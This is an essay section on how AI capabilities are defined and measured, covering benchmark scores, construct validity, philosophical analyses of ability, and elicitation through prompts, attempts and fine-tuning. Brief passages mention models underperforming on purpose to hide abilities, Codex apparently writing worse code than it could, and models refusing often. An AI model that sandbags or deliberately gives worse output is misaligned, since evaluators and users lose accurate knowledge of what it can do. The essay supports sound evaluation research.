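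*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Within eight months, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. That figure covers only the 218 projects tested before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the rest, it would have scored 14.6%, still far above the 8.3% of the next model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Goel, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*), and it scored 41.3%. Anthropic gives 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

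A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is hard to attribute to a convenient choice of tasks, because the makers fixed the projects before any of the later models existed. Whether Fable 5.2 can now do "most" of these projects is a separate question. A project qualifies only if the model's success probability on it is at least ρ, so the share that qualifies cannot exceed the mean success probability divided by ρ. If the mean is 41.3%, at most 46% of the projects qualify at ρ = 0.9, which is less than half. At ρ = 0.5 the limit is 83%, so a single score per model doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 has at least an even chance on most of the projects.

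The index's designers, as well as the marketplace, decided which tasks to include. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, and the designers excluded anything that required physical labour, long-term evaluation or direct contact with the client. The index therefore cannot measure how well a model deals with clients who don't know what they want, which is much of what makes freelancing difficult. It supports claims about self-contained digital projects, which are only part of remote labour.

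How much each project counts is also a choice. The main score counts all projects equally, while "dollars earned" weights each by its price. The average project cost $632.60, but the median was $200. An agent that completed only the cheaper half of the projects would therefore get a main score of 50% but earn at most about a sixth of the money. The main score is more useful to a freelancer worried about losing jobs, and "dollars earned" to an investor estimating revenue.

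The success rule matters as much as the weights. The Decoder reported that when the team tried AI judges instead of human ones, the AI judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high, although they ranked the models correctly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of the building, but its 3D model was flawed. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the flaws.

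Epoch AI built another family of tasks from work that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. The same models completed 17.9% and 20.8% of the freelance projects. Epoch's 65% includes credit for partly successful work and the freelance index gives none, so the gap does not mean that Epoch's work is easier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, applied the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, and none of six models met it, including the two in the title. Accurate figures about "real work" can therefore be chosen to make these models look either capable or weak.

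Task families drawn from real use also go out of date. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting as the use of AI grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and longer hours. If clients stop paying for the projects that models do well, a fresh sample will contain fewer of them, and models may score lower without having got worse. A fixed sample avoids this problem, so it is better for comparing models over time, but a fresh one is better for estimating how much of today's paid work a model could take on.

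### Whether the tasks belong together

Even a family of tasks with sensible weights may test unrelated skills. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where a *construct* is a trait, such as openness to experience, that researchers cannot observe directly and so study with questionnaires.

Kearns explains two ordinary checks. The first, *convergent validity*, is that tests of the same construct should agree, so a model that does better than most on one mathematics benchmark should do better than most on another. The second, *discriminant validity*, is that these tests should agree more closely with each other than with tests of other things. If two mathematics benchmarks correlated no better with each other than with a geography quiz, we would have evidence of a general tendency to do well on benchmarks,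 but not of a separate mathematical ability.

That situation is a danger with language models because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns's data cover 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, including counting objects, detecting sarcasm and working out which shape a piece of drawing code produces. The average correlation between pairs of subtasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that could be predicted from the model's size.

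Psychologists would normally analyse such data with a *latent factor model*, which treats every score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error. It has no place for the size of the system, since people do not come in sizes that predict their test results. Computer scientists have used *observational scaling laws*, which compress a table of scores into a few summary numbers and use these to predict results on other tests. They have no place for errors peculiar to one test, such as an awkward answer format. Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines the two approaches:

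capabilities of a model = w × log(size) + a remainder

transformed score on a subtask = L × capabilities + error

Size is the number of weights in the model. The vector w gives the effect of size on each of five hidden capabilities, and the remainder allows two models of the same size to differ. L contains the *loadings*, which describe how strongly a subtask depends on each capability. The error term covers anything specific to the subtask. The transformation accounts for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions and makes raw scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly near the maximum.

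In the ordinary latent factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the explained variation, and that factor rose with model size. Kearns argues that it was mostly a stand-in for size and that the structured model shows it to be an illusion. The structured model did split the variation more evenly, with 41%, 36% and 14% for its three largest factors. The first relates mainly to simple counting, parsing and judging sentiment, and the third to problems that require keeping track of several steps.

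However, Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped transformation but without size, and its factors were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation, rather than the inclusion of size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. One of the structured model's factors also tracks size more closely than the dominant factor did, which suggests that the model did not fully separate capability from scale.

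Kearns then tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict results on a new subtask. For each of the 19 subtasks, he estimated capabilities from the other 18. He used the lower-scoring 80% of models to work out how the held-out subtask depended on those capabilities, then predicted how the top 20% would score on it.

| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
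| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

Both methods that use other test results did far better than size alone, so results on some tasks help predict results on others. It is much less clear which of the two methods is better. The structured model had the smaller error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of that difference came from a single subtask about the order of events in time. Kearns calls these tests "out-of-distribution", but every held-out subtask came from the same benchmark and used the same multiple-choice format. The tests therefore don't show whether the estimates would be accurate for, say, a freelance architecture project.

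Construct validity gives a reason to prefer some families of tasks to others. A family supports predictions about its untested tasks only if scores on its tasks rise and fall together. Researchers still have to choose what to test, because the factors they find depend on which tests and models they include. Kearns used 19 subtasks that had been hard for earlier models, so the analysis could find only abilities that those subtasks require. Even when the analysis clearly separates two skills, a buyer still has to decide how much each one matters.

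### Breadth in place of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) doubt that evaluation needs to assume hidden abilities. They argue that researchers who test models for "intelligence" combine three assumptions. *Generality* is the aim of building systems that do well across many tasks. *Stability* is the belief that some fixed set of tasks is the right one to master. *Realism* is the belief that intelligence is a real property which explains success. They want to keep generality and drop stability and realism.

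They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, Q. This is the mean success rate again, with Q in place of μ. They argue for this definition partly on the grounds that scores on supposed tests of intelligence are a poor guide to anything else. Models that do better on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, do not reliably do better on LMArena, where people choose between two models' answers. This is a good reason not to treat the puzzles as a measure of everything, though the mismatch is partly due to people's preferences also depending on tone and style.

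A thought experiment is meant to show that generality does not depend on anything else. Three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises average performance across the three sports and succeeds. The second decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence", which cannot meet the conflicting demands of the three games. But the first engineer succeeds at polo because polo was already in the task set Q. If the customer later wants a robot that can swim, the first robot may fail as badly as the second did at polo.

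Dhar and colleagues point out that a mean can hide important differences, since one system may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. They therefore add a measure of how a system's success is spread across difficulty levels, and take the reciprocal of the spread as a direct measure of generality. A model that succeeds on all the easy tasks and then declines sharply as difficulty rises has a small spread and so a high generality. Used alone, this measure gives the odd result that a model solving everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond is about 32 times as general as one solving everything up to difficulty 10. The spread measures how consistently a model's failures follow difficulty, so it needs to be paired with a measure of how hard a task the model can solve.

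They also argue that testing on many tasks gives a better estimate of performance across Q. They put the error at roughly 1/√(nm) for n tasks with m questions each. But their derivation also contains a 1/√n term, which asking more questions about the same tasks does not reduce, because we would learn little about a model's performance on polo even from a thousand questions about handball.

Kearns's results partly support Dhar and colleagues' doubts about intelligence. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac found a factor that influenced every benchmark in its data and named it "Artificial General Ability", but Kearns suspects that it was another stand-in for model size. Kearns does, however, estimate several hidden capabilities, and they help to predict results on new subtasks. Dhar and colleagues say that positing such capabilities brings no practical gain. The evidence so far doesn't refute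 them, because the scaling-law method predicted about as well using summary numbers that nobody has to regard as real abilities.

Even if we give up the search for intelligence, we still have to choose Q. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", but a sample can only be representative of a particular population. A hospital and a game studio would choose different populations, and each would be right about its own work. Usually, the person who will rely on the model is best placed to choose, because they know which tasks will come up and deal with the consequences when it fails. Developers who sell to both customers cannot know either mix of tasks in detail, but they can publish separate results for each kind of task and let customers apply their own weights.

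## Is reliable success enough for a capability?

Two people who agree on the task family, the weights and the threshold can still disagree about whether a model that passes can add. One may object that the model got its answers the wrong way, for instance by reciting totals it had seen in training. Harding and Sharadin think such objections defeat any definition based on success alone. Their alternative draws on a century of philosophical work on human abilities and shares some of its difficulties.

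### What a definition has to explain

The running example is a man named Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Judging one vase correctly is weak evidence that he can, because he could have guessed. A definition of ability should therefore depend on reliability, since the more consistently Kevin is right, the better the evidence that he has the skill. This requirement excludes UNIFORM, the imaginary model that prints random tokens, and explains why a few hand-picked successes are unconvincing.

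Some researchers use "can" more loosely. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) says a model can do a task if it solves the task in at least one of four attempts, and separately reports how many tasks the model solves in all four. This causes few problems with four attempts, but with enough attempts even UNIFORM would print any given total. The past tense is looser still. Boylan and Schultheis point out in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis* that "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" can imply that Luc did lift it. They argue that the sentence also presupposes that he tried. So a report that a model "was able to" find a flaw in a program may describe one successful attempt rather than a general ability.

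Harding and Sharadin next require a distinction between *competence* and *performance*, which they take from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Kevin doesn't lose his ability to spot forgeries when the light is bad or he is distracted. Similarly, a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with another hasn't necessarily gained an ability in between.

Together, these two requirements suggest what Harding and Sharadin call the *orthodox analysis*: a model can do X if, in some background conditions, it reliably does X across the tasks. They believe that most people who work on machine learning mean this by "capabilities". It amounts to the definition of a threshold capability with "in some background conditions" added and without specific numbers.

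The name comes from a weaker view about human ability. In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) describe an orthodox account under which someone can do a thing if doing it is compatible with the relevant facts about them and their situation. Their counterexample is Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard but says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Nothing about Susie or the board rules out a bullseye, so her claim is true under this account, although few listeners would accept it. The version for models requires reliable success, so Susie is not a counterexample to it. To reject that version, Harding and Sharadin need a case in which a model succeeds reliably but still lacks the ability.

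### Right answers by coincidence

Kevin might classify a long series of vases correctly because he has seen them all before and memorised their labels. Or he might be picking out the worn vases in a collection where those happen to be the forgeries. In either case he could not identify an unfamiliar forgery in good condition. Harding and Sharadin conclude that a definition must also satisfy *non-coincidence*, meaning that it should explain why accidental successes are not evidence of ability and provide a way to identify them.

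Their example for language models is the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model prints 57, which is the correct sum, but only because the prompt tells it to. In a variant, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to print 57.

These examples show that one right answer may be a coincidence, but they don't refute the orthodox analysis. Of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, only 38 add up to 57, so a model that always prints 57 fails on more than 99% of the family. The orthodox analysis has a problem only if the prompt can change with the task. Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function that turns a task into an input. A tester could therefore work out each total first and write "Whatever I ask, output 57" for 23 + 34, "output 58" for 24 + 34, and so on. With this strategy, a model that cannot add gets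 all 8,100 sums right, so it counts as able to add under the orthodox analysis.

One might reply that the tester did the adding, so the success belongs to the model and the tester together, just as it would belong to a model and its calculator if the model had used one. This reply seems correct, but it relies on where the answers came from, which the orthodox analysis ignores.

Harding and Sharadin also cite two real cases. The first concerns natural language inference, which means deciding whether a conclusion follows from given premises. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did very well on the standard benchmarks. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues found that three simple rules about syntax could largely explain its success. Under one of these rules, a conclusion follows if it reuses enough of the premise's words, so "the judge was called by the lawyer" would wrongly imply "the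 judge called the lawyer". BERT did worse on examples the researchers had built to make the rules fail. In the second case, Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 had largely memorised the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a well-known dataset for testing causal reasoning.

Both cases involve old models, so they show how a test can mislead rather than what current models do. Recent studies often include checks for such shortcuts. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) tested whether models are sensitive to emphasis, which can change what a sentence means. The models did better on the real test items than on control items, which suggests they were not just applying a simple rule about syntax. In a further experiment, ad hoc markers of emphasis generally lowered accuracy, but every model still did better than chance by one scoring method. The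 models seem to have learned something that extends to unfamiliar cases, though less reliably.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, another paper from 2026, makes the inference that Harding and Sharadin reject. It sets a minimum success probability for calling a task reliably solvable, and holds that reaching this minimum ensures that the model has the "intrinsic features" the task requires. The minimum excludes lucky guesses but not memorised answers, which a model can repeat as dependably as answers it has worked out.

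### Trying to add

Philosophers have long suggested that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried, a view called the *conditional analysis* of ability. Harding and Sharadin adapt it to models without assuming that models have intentions. On their definition, a model can do X if, in some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across the tasks when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. They say that a model is "trying" to do X when its output is directed at X in this sense.

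A good explanation predicts what would happen if circumstances changed, so Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test. A model's output is directed at addition if it changes when the input changes in a relevant way and stays the same when the change is irrelevant. Replacing 23 with 24 in "What is 23 + 34?" is a relevant change, but rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" is not. The model told to print 57 fails because it still prints 57 after the numbers change. The model that prints random numbers fails because its answer varies even when only the wording changes. The output doesn't have to be correct, since a model can try to add and get the sum wrong.

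The test needs some corrections, because a perfect adder could fail it. If the tester changes 23 + 34 to 24 + 33, the adder would correctly answer 57 both times, but the test expects a relevant change like this to produce a different output. The obvious remedy is to use only changes that alter the right answer.

The random model can also pass by chance. If it picks evenly among the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60, it has about an 8% chance of passing one relevant and one irrelevant change. With five rewordings instead of one, the chance drops below one in 100,000. But a model that really adds and occasionally makes mistakes will also give a different answer to some rewordings, so the tester has to compare how often answers change rather than require that they never do.

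Memorisation is harder to detect. Suppose a model has memorised that 23 + 34 is 57 and guesses wildly on unfamiliar sums. After a relevant change to the sum, it will usually print a different number, which is all the test requires. Harding and Sharadin say that wrong answers to unseen sums would reveal the memorisation. That is true, but those are wrong answers on other tasks, and an ordinary test with new sums would provide the same evidence. They also cannot fix the test by requiring the new answers to be right, because then no model could try and fail.

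The result can also depend on where the tester makes the change. Under the prompting strategy that tells the model each total, if the tester changes 23 to 24 in the question but leaves the instruction to print 57, the model prints 57 and fails the test. If the tester instead runs a new sum through the same strategy, the dictated total changes too, and the model passes. To detect the trick, the tester has to suspect it and find a change after which a model that adds would give a different output from one that copies. Harding and Sharadin make this point about rival explanations in general, so how good the test is depends on which rivals the tester thinks of.

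### What the protocol throws away

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a five-step protocol. For three-digit addition, it would go as follows:

1. Fix the success rule and draw many sums, say 1,000.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as a plain question and a prompt that asks the model to write out the carries.
3. Under each set of conditions, give the model every sum and record its outputs.
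4. Check each output with a test chosen in advance, such as the behavioural one, and discard the outputs that are not directed at addition.
5. Conclude that the model can add if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably gets the remaining sums right. Otherwise, conclude that it cannot.

The fourth step separates this protocol from an ordinary benchmark. For a given task, let q be the chance that the model's output is directed at the task, c the chance of success when it is, and k the chance of success when it is not. The success probability is then

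p = qc + (1 − q)k

An ordinary test estimates p, while the protocol is meant to estimate c alone. The difference can be large, as three imaginary models show. Each model behaves consistently across the family of tasks being tested. The reciter has memorised every task in that family, but nothing beyond it.

| | q | c | k | p | Reaches ρ = 0.9? | Capable on Harding and Sharadin's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
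| Ordinary adder | 1 | 0.95 | – | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| Frequent refuser | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.095 | No | Yes |
| Reciter | 0 | – | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes | No attempts to judge |

Harding and Sharadin's verdict on the refuser is more useful to someone worried about misuse, but someone who needs the sums done would get more from the low value of p. They suggest reporting separately how often a model tries, which would help both readers. They also think that training on human preferences, the usual way of teaching a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, mostly lowers q and leaves c as it was.

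When q is low, however, few outputs remain. If a model tries only 12 of the 1,000 sums and gets all 12 right, it may be an excellent adder, or it may attempt only easy sums. Harding and Sharadin advise caution in such cases. UNIFORM, which never tries to add, is a problem for the definition itself. In elementary logic, "if it tries, it succeeds" is true whenever the model doesn't try. If we read the condition that way, it is true of UNIFORM on every sum, and the definition implies that UNIFORM can add. The definition therefore needs to require a minimum amount of trying.

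Discarding outputs can also remove genuine failures. The model that drops every carry answers 324 to 178 + 256. Its answer changes to 325 if the tester changes 178 to 179, and stays at 324 if the tester rewords the question. By the behavioural test, the model is trying to add and failing, which seems right. But the definition requires the *best* explanation, and "it adds the columns and drops the carries" predicts this model's outputs better than "it adds". By that standard, the tester should discard all the model's outputs, right and wrong, which leaves none to judge.

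Consistent errors can always be excused in this way. Suppose a model adds two numbers correctly unless either begins with a 9, in which case it subtracts. It gets about 79% of three-digit sums right. An evaluator could decide that the model wasn't trying to add when it subtracted, discard the other 21%, and report a perfect record. Harding and Sharadin require evaluators to choose the test in advance, which prevents excuses made up afterwards, but the evaluator still has to decide which errors count as failed attempts. The behavioural test sensibly counts the subtractions as failures. The greater risk is that an evaluator will excuse them under the looser standard of best explanation.

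Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other limits. For some abilities, such as translation, any change to the input may be relevant, so there may be nothing irrelevant to vary. It's also unclear how much a tester must reword a question before a memorised answer no longer helps. And the test cannot distinguish two abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions. Harding and Sharadin think evaluators may then have to intervene on the model's internal representations.

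*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts two ways to define a capability. Under the first, a model can add over a certain range of inputs if its outputs there approximately match the sums. Under the second, it can add if it contains any *circuit*, a group of connected parts of the network, that performs addition, even if that circuit is never active and so never affects an answer. Harding and Sharadin's definition is more demanding than the second because it also requires the model to produce correct outputs in some conditions. They treat a circuit as evidence about what the model is doing when it answers, which seems the better use for it.

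### Can the model try?

According to the simple conditional analysis of human ability, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025), a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. But a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses presumably still had the ability to make it. The philosopher J. L. Austin made this kind of counterexample famous in 1956. It is only a weak objection to Harding and Sharadin's definition, which allows an occasional miss because it requires only that trying reliably leads to success.

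Keith Lehrer's 1968 example raises a more serious problem. Someone has a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If this person chose to take one from a bowl, they would succeed. But they cannot choose to, so they seem unable to take one, although the conditional is true.

Harding and Sharadin consider a similar case, in which safety training works so well that no prompt could ever make a model attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, though they are unsure whether such a conditional has a definite truth value. Even so, most people would say that the training had removed the ability.

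Harding and Sharadin point to the *act conditional analysis* of Mandelkern and colleagues as a possible repair. On this view, a person can do something if there is an action *practically available* to them and they would do that thing if they tried the action. Lehrer's phobic person has no available action that leads to taking a sweet. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring an action's availability by the probability that the model outputs text that counts as performing it. If no prompt gives hate speech more than a negligible probability, hate speech isn't available to the model.

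UNIFORM counts as an adder merely because it never tries, and the same idea would rule it out. But availability comes in degrees, so the repaired definition would need a threshold for trying as well as one for succeeding. It would require q to be high enough in some conditions and c to be high in those same conditions. The evaluator's choice of thresholds would matter as much as it does under the "most tasks" definition.

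Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, doubt that any conditional analysis can explain what abilities are. They modify Lehrer's example so that a therapist has misled the patient, Mari, into believing that she has no phobia. Mari could reasonably decide to take a red sweet, so on one reading of "practically available" the act conditional analysis implies that she can take one, yet she cannot even try. Their deeper objection is that the analysis assumes an ability to perform *basic actions*, such as raising an arm, which a person does without doing anything else first. A theory of ability ought to explain that ability too.

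This circularity is easier to avoid for a language model than for a person. A language model's closest equivalent to a basic action is printing a token, and we can calculate the probability of each token from the model's scores and the sampling method, without a prior notion of ability. Kearl and Wallace also distinguish what abilities are from when sentences with "can" are true. Evaluators mainly need to know when such sentences are true, and a conditional analysis may still provide that answer.

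The encyclopedia restricts the word "ability" to agents, so a glass has a disposition to break but no abilities. A model that isn't an agent would also have no abilities in this sense. Harding and Sharadin take no position on whether models are agents, and their protocol would work the same way if we called the results dispositions.

### Can a wider family do the same work?

A defender of the "most tasks" definition can answer that coincidental success is a sign that the family of tasks was too narrow. If we add sums that are reworded, altered or new to the model, a model that succeeds by coincidence should start to fail, so we don't need to ask what its outputs are directed at.

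Some researchers define capabilities in roughly this way. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) says that a model has a capability if its average performance over distributions of questions and prompts is well above a baseline and remains so when the questions and prompts change slightly in meaning. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar test items. It treats a single failure as an observation to investigate, since the cause could be ambiguous wording or a mistake in reading the model's answer.

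This reply works for memorisation. A model that has memorised a benchmark of 1,000 three-digit sums and fails all others gets about 0.12% of the 810,000 possible sums right, so under the threshold definition it cannot add. It would be a mistake to infer from its perfect benchmark score that it can. At the other extreme, Harding and Sharadin accept that if Kevin had memorised every existing Ming vase, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, a model with a complete table of the 810,000 totals can add three-digit numbers, and the two definitions agree again.

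Shortcuts are harder for a task-based definition to handle, because they may fail only on rare tasks. Suppose Kevin sorts vases by wear, and this gives the right answer for 97% of the vases on the market. With δ at 0.05, Kevin has the threshold capability. Adding well-preserved forgeries to the task family doesn't change this if they are weighted by how often they appear on the market. The defender could give them more weight, but then μ would no longer describe the market.

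It would be better to report two results, one for the ordinary mix of vases and one for vases chosen so that wear does not indicate authenticity. Kevin would pass on the ordinary mix but fail on the chosen vases. Harding and Sharadin reach a similar position by distinguishing a general ability from one specific to a setting. An auctioneer who handles only vases that Kevin has memorised can sensibly employ him, even though Kevin has no general ability to spot forgeries.

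Widening the family doesn't help with the frequent refuser, which will refuse the altered sums as well. To count it as capable, the defender has to look for background conditions in which it tries, or count only the cases in which it tries. Romy Jaster's "success view", a recent theory of human ability, is a precedent for the second option. As the encyclopedia summarises it, a person has an ability if they succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. This is close to "most tasks" with an added condition about trying. For models, it would mean replacing p(t) in the threshold formula with the chance of success when the model tries, and we would again have to decide which failures were attempts.

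The threshold definition also does not distinguish a model that carries digits from one that looks up totals. The difference matters for four-digit sums, where a model that carries will probably succeed and a model with a table of three-digit sums will have no entry. The defender can extend the family to four digits and test again, but a larger table could pass that test too, and the same question would arise about five. Evidence of how the model gets its totals gives a reason to expect success or failure on untested sums, though a shop whose bills never exceed three digits does not need it.

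## How does having a capability differ from eliciting it?

Suppose a model gets 30% of three-digit sums right when asked a plain question, and 96% when asked to write out the carries. The weights are the same in both tests. If the model can add now, it presumably could before anyone thought of the second prompt, and a tester who tried only the plain question would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't. On this view, the definition of a capability specifies what would make "this model can add" true, while elicitation is a way to find out whether it is true.

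If a model has a capability whenever some prompt can elicit it, success is better evidence than failure. A long run of right answers under one prompt shows that a suitable prompt exists, but a long run of wrong answers shows only that the tester hasn't found one. Nobody can try every prompt, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^2500 prompts of 500 tokens. A model may also underperform on purpose, in which case even a long search may not find a prompt that works.

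Success can also mislead when a tester tries many prompts on a small test. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting any sum right, whatever the prompt, and a tester tries 1,000 prompts on the same ten sums. If the results are independent, the tester has about a 62% chance of finding at least one prompt that yields ten right answers. On new sums, the model would still get only about half right with that prompt.

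On the opposing view, there was nothing definite to find out, because "this model can add" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the permitted prompts, tools, attempts and further training. The claim "this car can reach 200 kilometres an hour" also depends on conditions, since most cars could reach that speed if dropped from an aeroplane, but listeners know that the speaker means on a level road. There is much less agreement about which conditions to assume for language models.

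The objection is right that the claim needs limits. Once they are set, the claim is true or false whether or not anyone has found a prompt that works. An example is "Some prompt of at most 500 tokens, the same for every sum, gets this model to 95% accuracy." The orthodox analysis mistakenly leaves the limits open, because it requires only reliable success in *some* background conditions.

### One prompt for all tasks, or one for each

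Write p(t, b) for the model's success probability on task t under background conditions b, and B for the set of conditions that the claim permits. The threshold formula can then take two forms. In the first, a single b has to work for most of the family:

there is a b in B such that μ({t ∈ T : p(t, b) ≥ ρ}) ≥ 1 − δ

In the second, each task can have its own b:

μ({t ∈ T : there is a b in B such that p(t, b) ≥ ρ}) ≥ 1 − δ

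The only difference is the order of "there is a b" and "for most tasks", but that order can determine whether the model counts as having the capability. Suppose one prompt works only when the first number begins with 1, 2 or 3, another only when it begins with 4, 5 or 6, and a third only when it begins with 7, 8 or 9. Each prompt works for a different third of the 810,000 sums, so the best single prompt gives a qualifying share of 33%, while using the best prompt for each sum gives 100%.

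In this example the higher figure seems fair, because anyone can see the first digit and pick the right prompt. A tester could write that choice into a short program and treat the program as one set of conditions, and the first formula would then give 100% as well. The higher figure would seem unfair if picking the right prompt required working out the total first, because the person choosing would then be doing the addition.

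In the extreme case, the prompt can contain the answer. Under the second formula, any model that can copy a number then counts as having the capability, as it did under the orthodox analysis when the tester dictated each total. The first formula avoids this problem only if b is a fixed setting or a rule that picks the prompt without using the answer.

Help can also come from the program around the model, called a *scaffold* or *harness*, which supplies tools and manages the steps. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had models write harnesses for tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. On one platform, harnesses written by stronger models raised accuracy by 0.31, while those the tested model wrote for itself raised it by 0.17. Several techniques associated with higher scores did part of the reasoning in code, such as handling negated questions or solving predictable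 sub-problems. The 0.17 gain is reasonable evidence of an ability that the plain test missed, since the model supplied the help itself. The rest of the 0.31 gain may come from abilities that the stronger models put into the harness.

### A hundred tries

Repeated attempts raise the same difficulty. If a model solves a task with probability 0.05 and its attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 0.994. It needs 45 attempts to reach ρ = 0.9. With no limit on attempts, even UNIFORM, the model that prints random tokens, would eventually produce every total. So b should include the number of attempts, and B has to cap it.

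This calculation applies to a single task. In a family of tasks, more attempts don't help with those the model always fails. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 solved about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help most with the mixed third, but they might also help with some of the failures. METR runs each task six times, and a task with a success probability of 0.05 has a 74% chance of going unsolved in all six runs.

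Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by giving six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 999 submissions per run on five benchmarks. In one condition the model learned after each submission whether it was right, and in the other it learned only that the system had saved its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without.

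Even the figures without feedback are generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right. When they scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Rates fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

Feedback belongs in B if the user would have it. A programmer can run the tests after each attempt, and an intruder knows when a login has worked. Feedback about which answer to an exam question is right doesn't belong in B, because a user who could give it wouldn't need to ask the question.

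### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Prompts and repeated attempts don't change a model's weights, but further training does. With enough training, a developer can teach a model almost any narrow skill, so an ability that appears after training may not have been there before.

The best-known attempt to draw this line is in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex, an early model for writing programs. Chen and colleagues call a model capable of a task X if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform X, and they give two sufficient conditions:

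1. People can get the model to perform X by prompting, by training on far less data than the original training used, by altering the network directly, or by some other technique that draws on latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities".
2. There is another task Y that the model could do only by doing X, and the model is capable of Y.

The first condition is circular, since a tester must know which capabilities a model already has to tell whether a technique added any. The tester can independently check only the amount of data, and a small amount doesn't show that the model already had the ability. A list of all 810,000 three-digit sums with their totals would take roughly eight million tokens, a tiny fraction of what a large model learns from. A model that memorised the list would have learned the totals from it, but the training would count as revealing an existing ability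 because it used so little data.

Testing a model on tasks it wasn't trained on helps distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching it. If training on 50 sums raises a model's success rate from 30% to 95% across a family of 810,000 sums, the training examples cannot have given it the answers to the other 809,950. But it remains unclear whether the model already had a method for adding or quickly learned one from the examples.

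Chen and colleagues needed the definition to say when a model is *misaligned*. They called a model misaligned if it gives a worse answer than the user wants, even though it could give a better one and could tell which the user wanted. In their experiment, they put three solved programming problems before each new one. Codex wrote worse code when these examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. They concluded that the model could write better code than it did.

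They also considered another explanation, that the prompt was so unusual that the model was *not* capable of writing good code after seeing buggy code. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the training data contained plenty of bad code. But the possibility shows that the truth of "Codex can write this program" can depend on b. The claim may be true when b is free to vary and false when b has to include three buggy examples. The clean prompts supported the claim with b free to vary.

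Beth Barnes applied the same definition to addition in a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website. In her example, adding one-digit numbers is part of adding three-digit numbers. A researcher briefly trains a model on three-digit sums and finds that it also gets better at one-digit sums. If the training was so slight that it only revealed what the model could already do, the original model was performing below its ability on one-digit sums. Barnes added that she had no precise criterion for when training is slight enough, and that a clearer one would be good.

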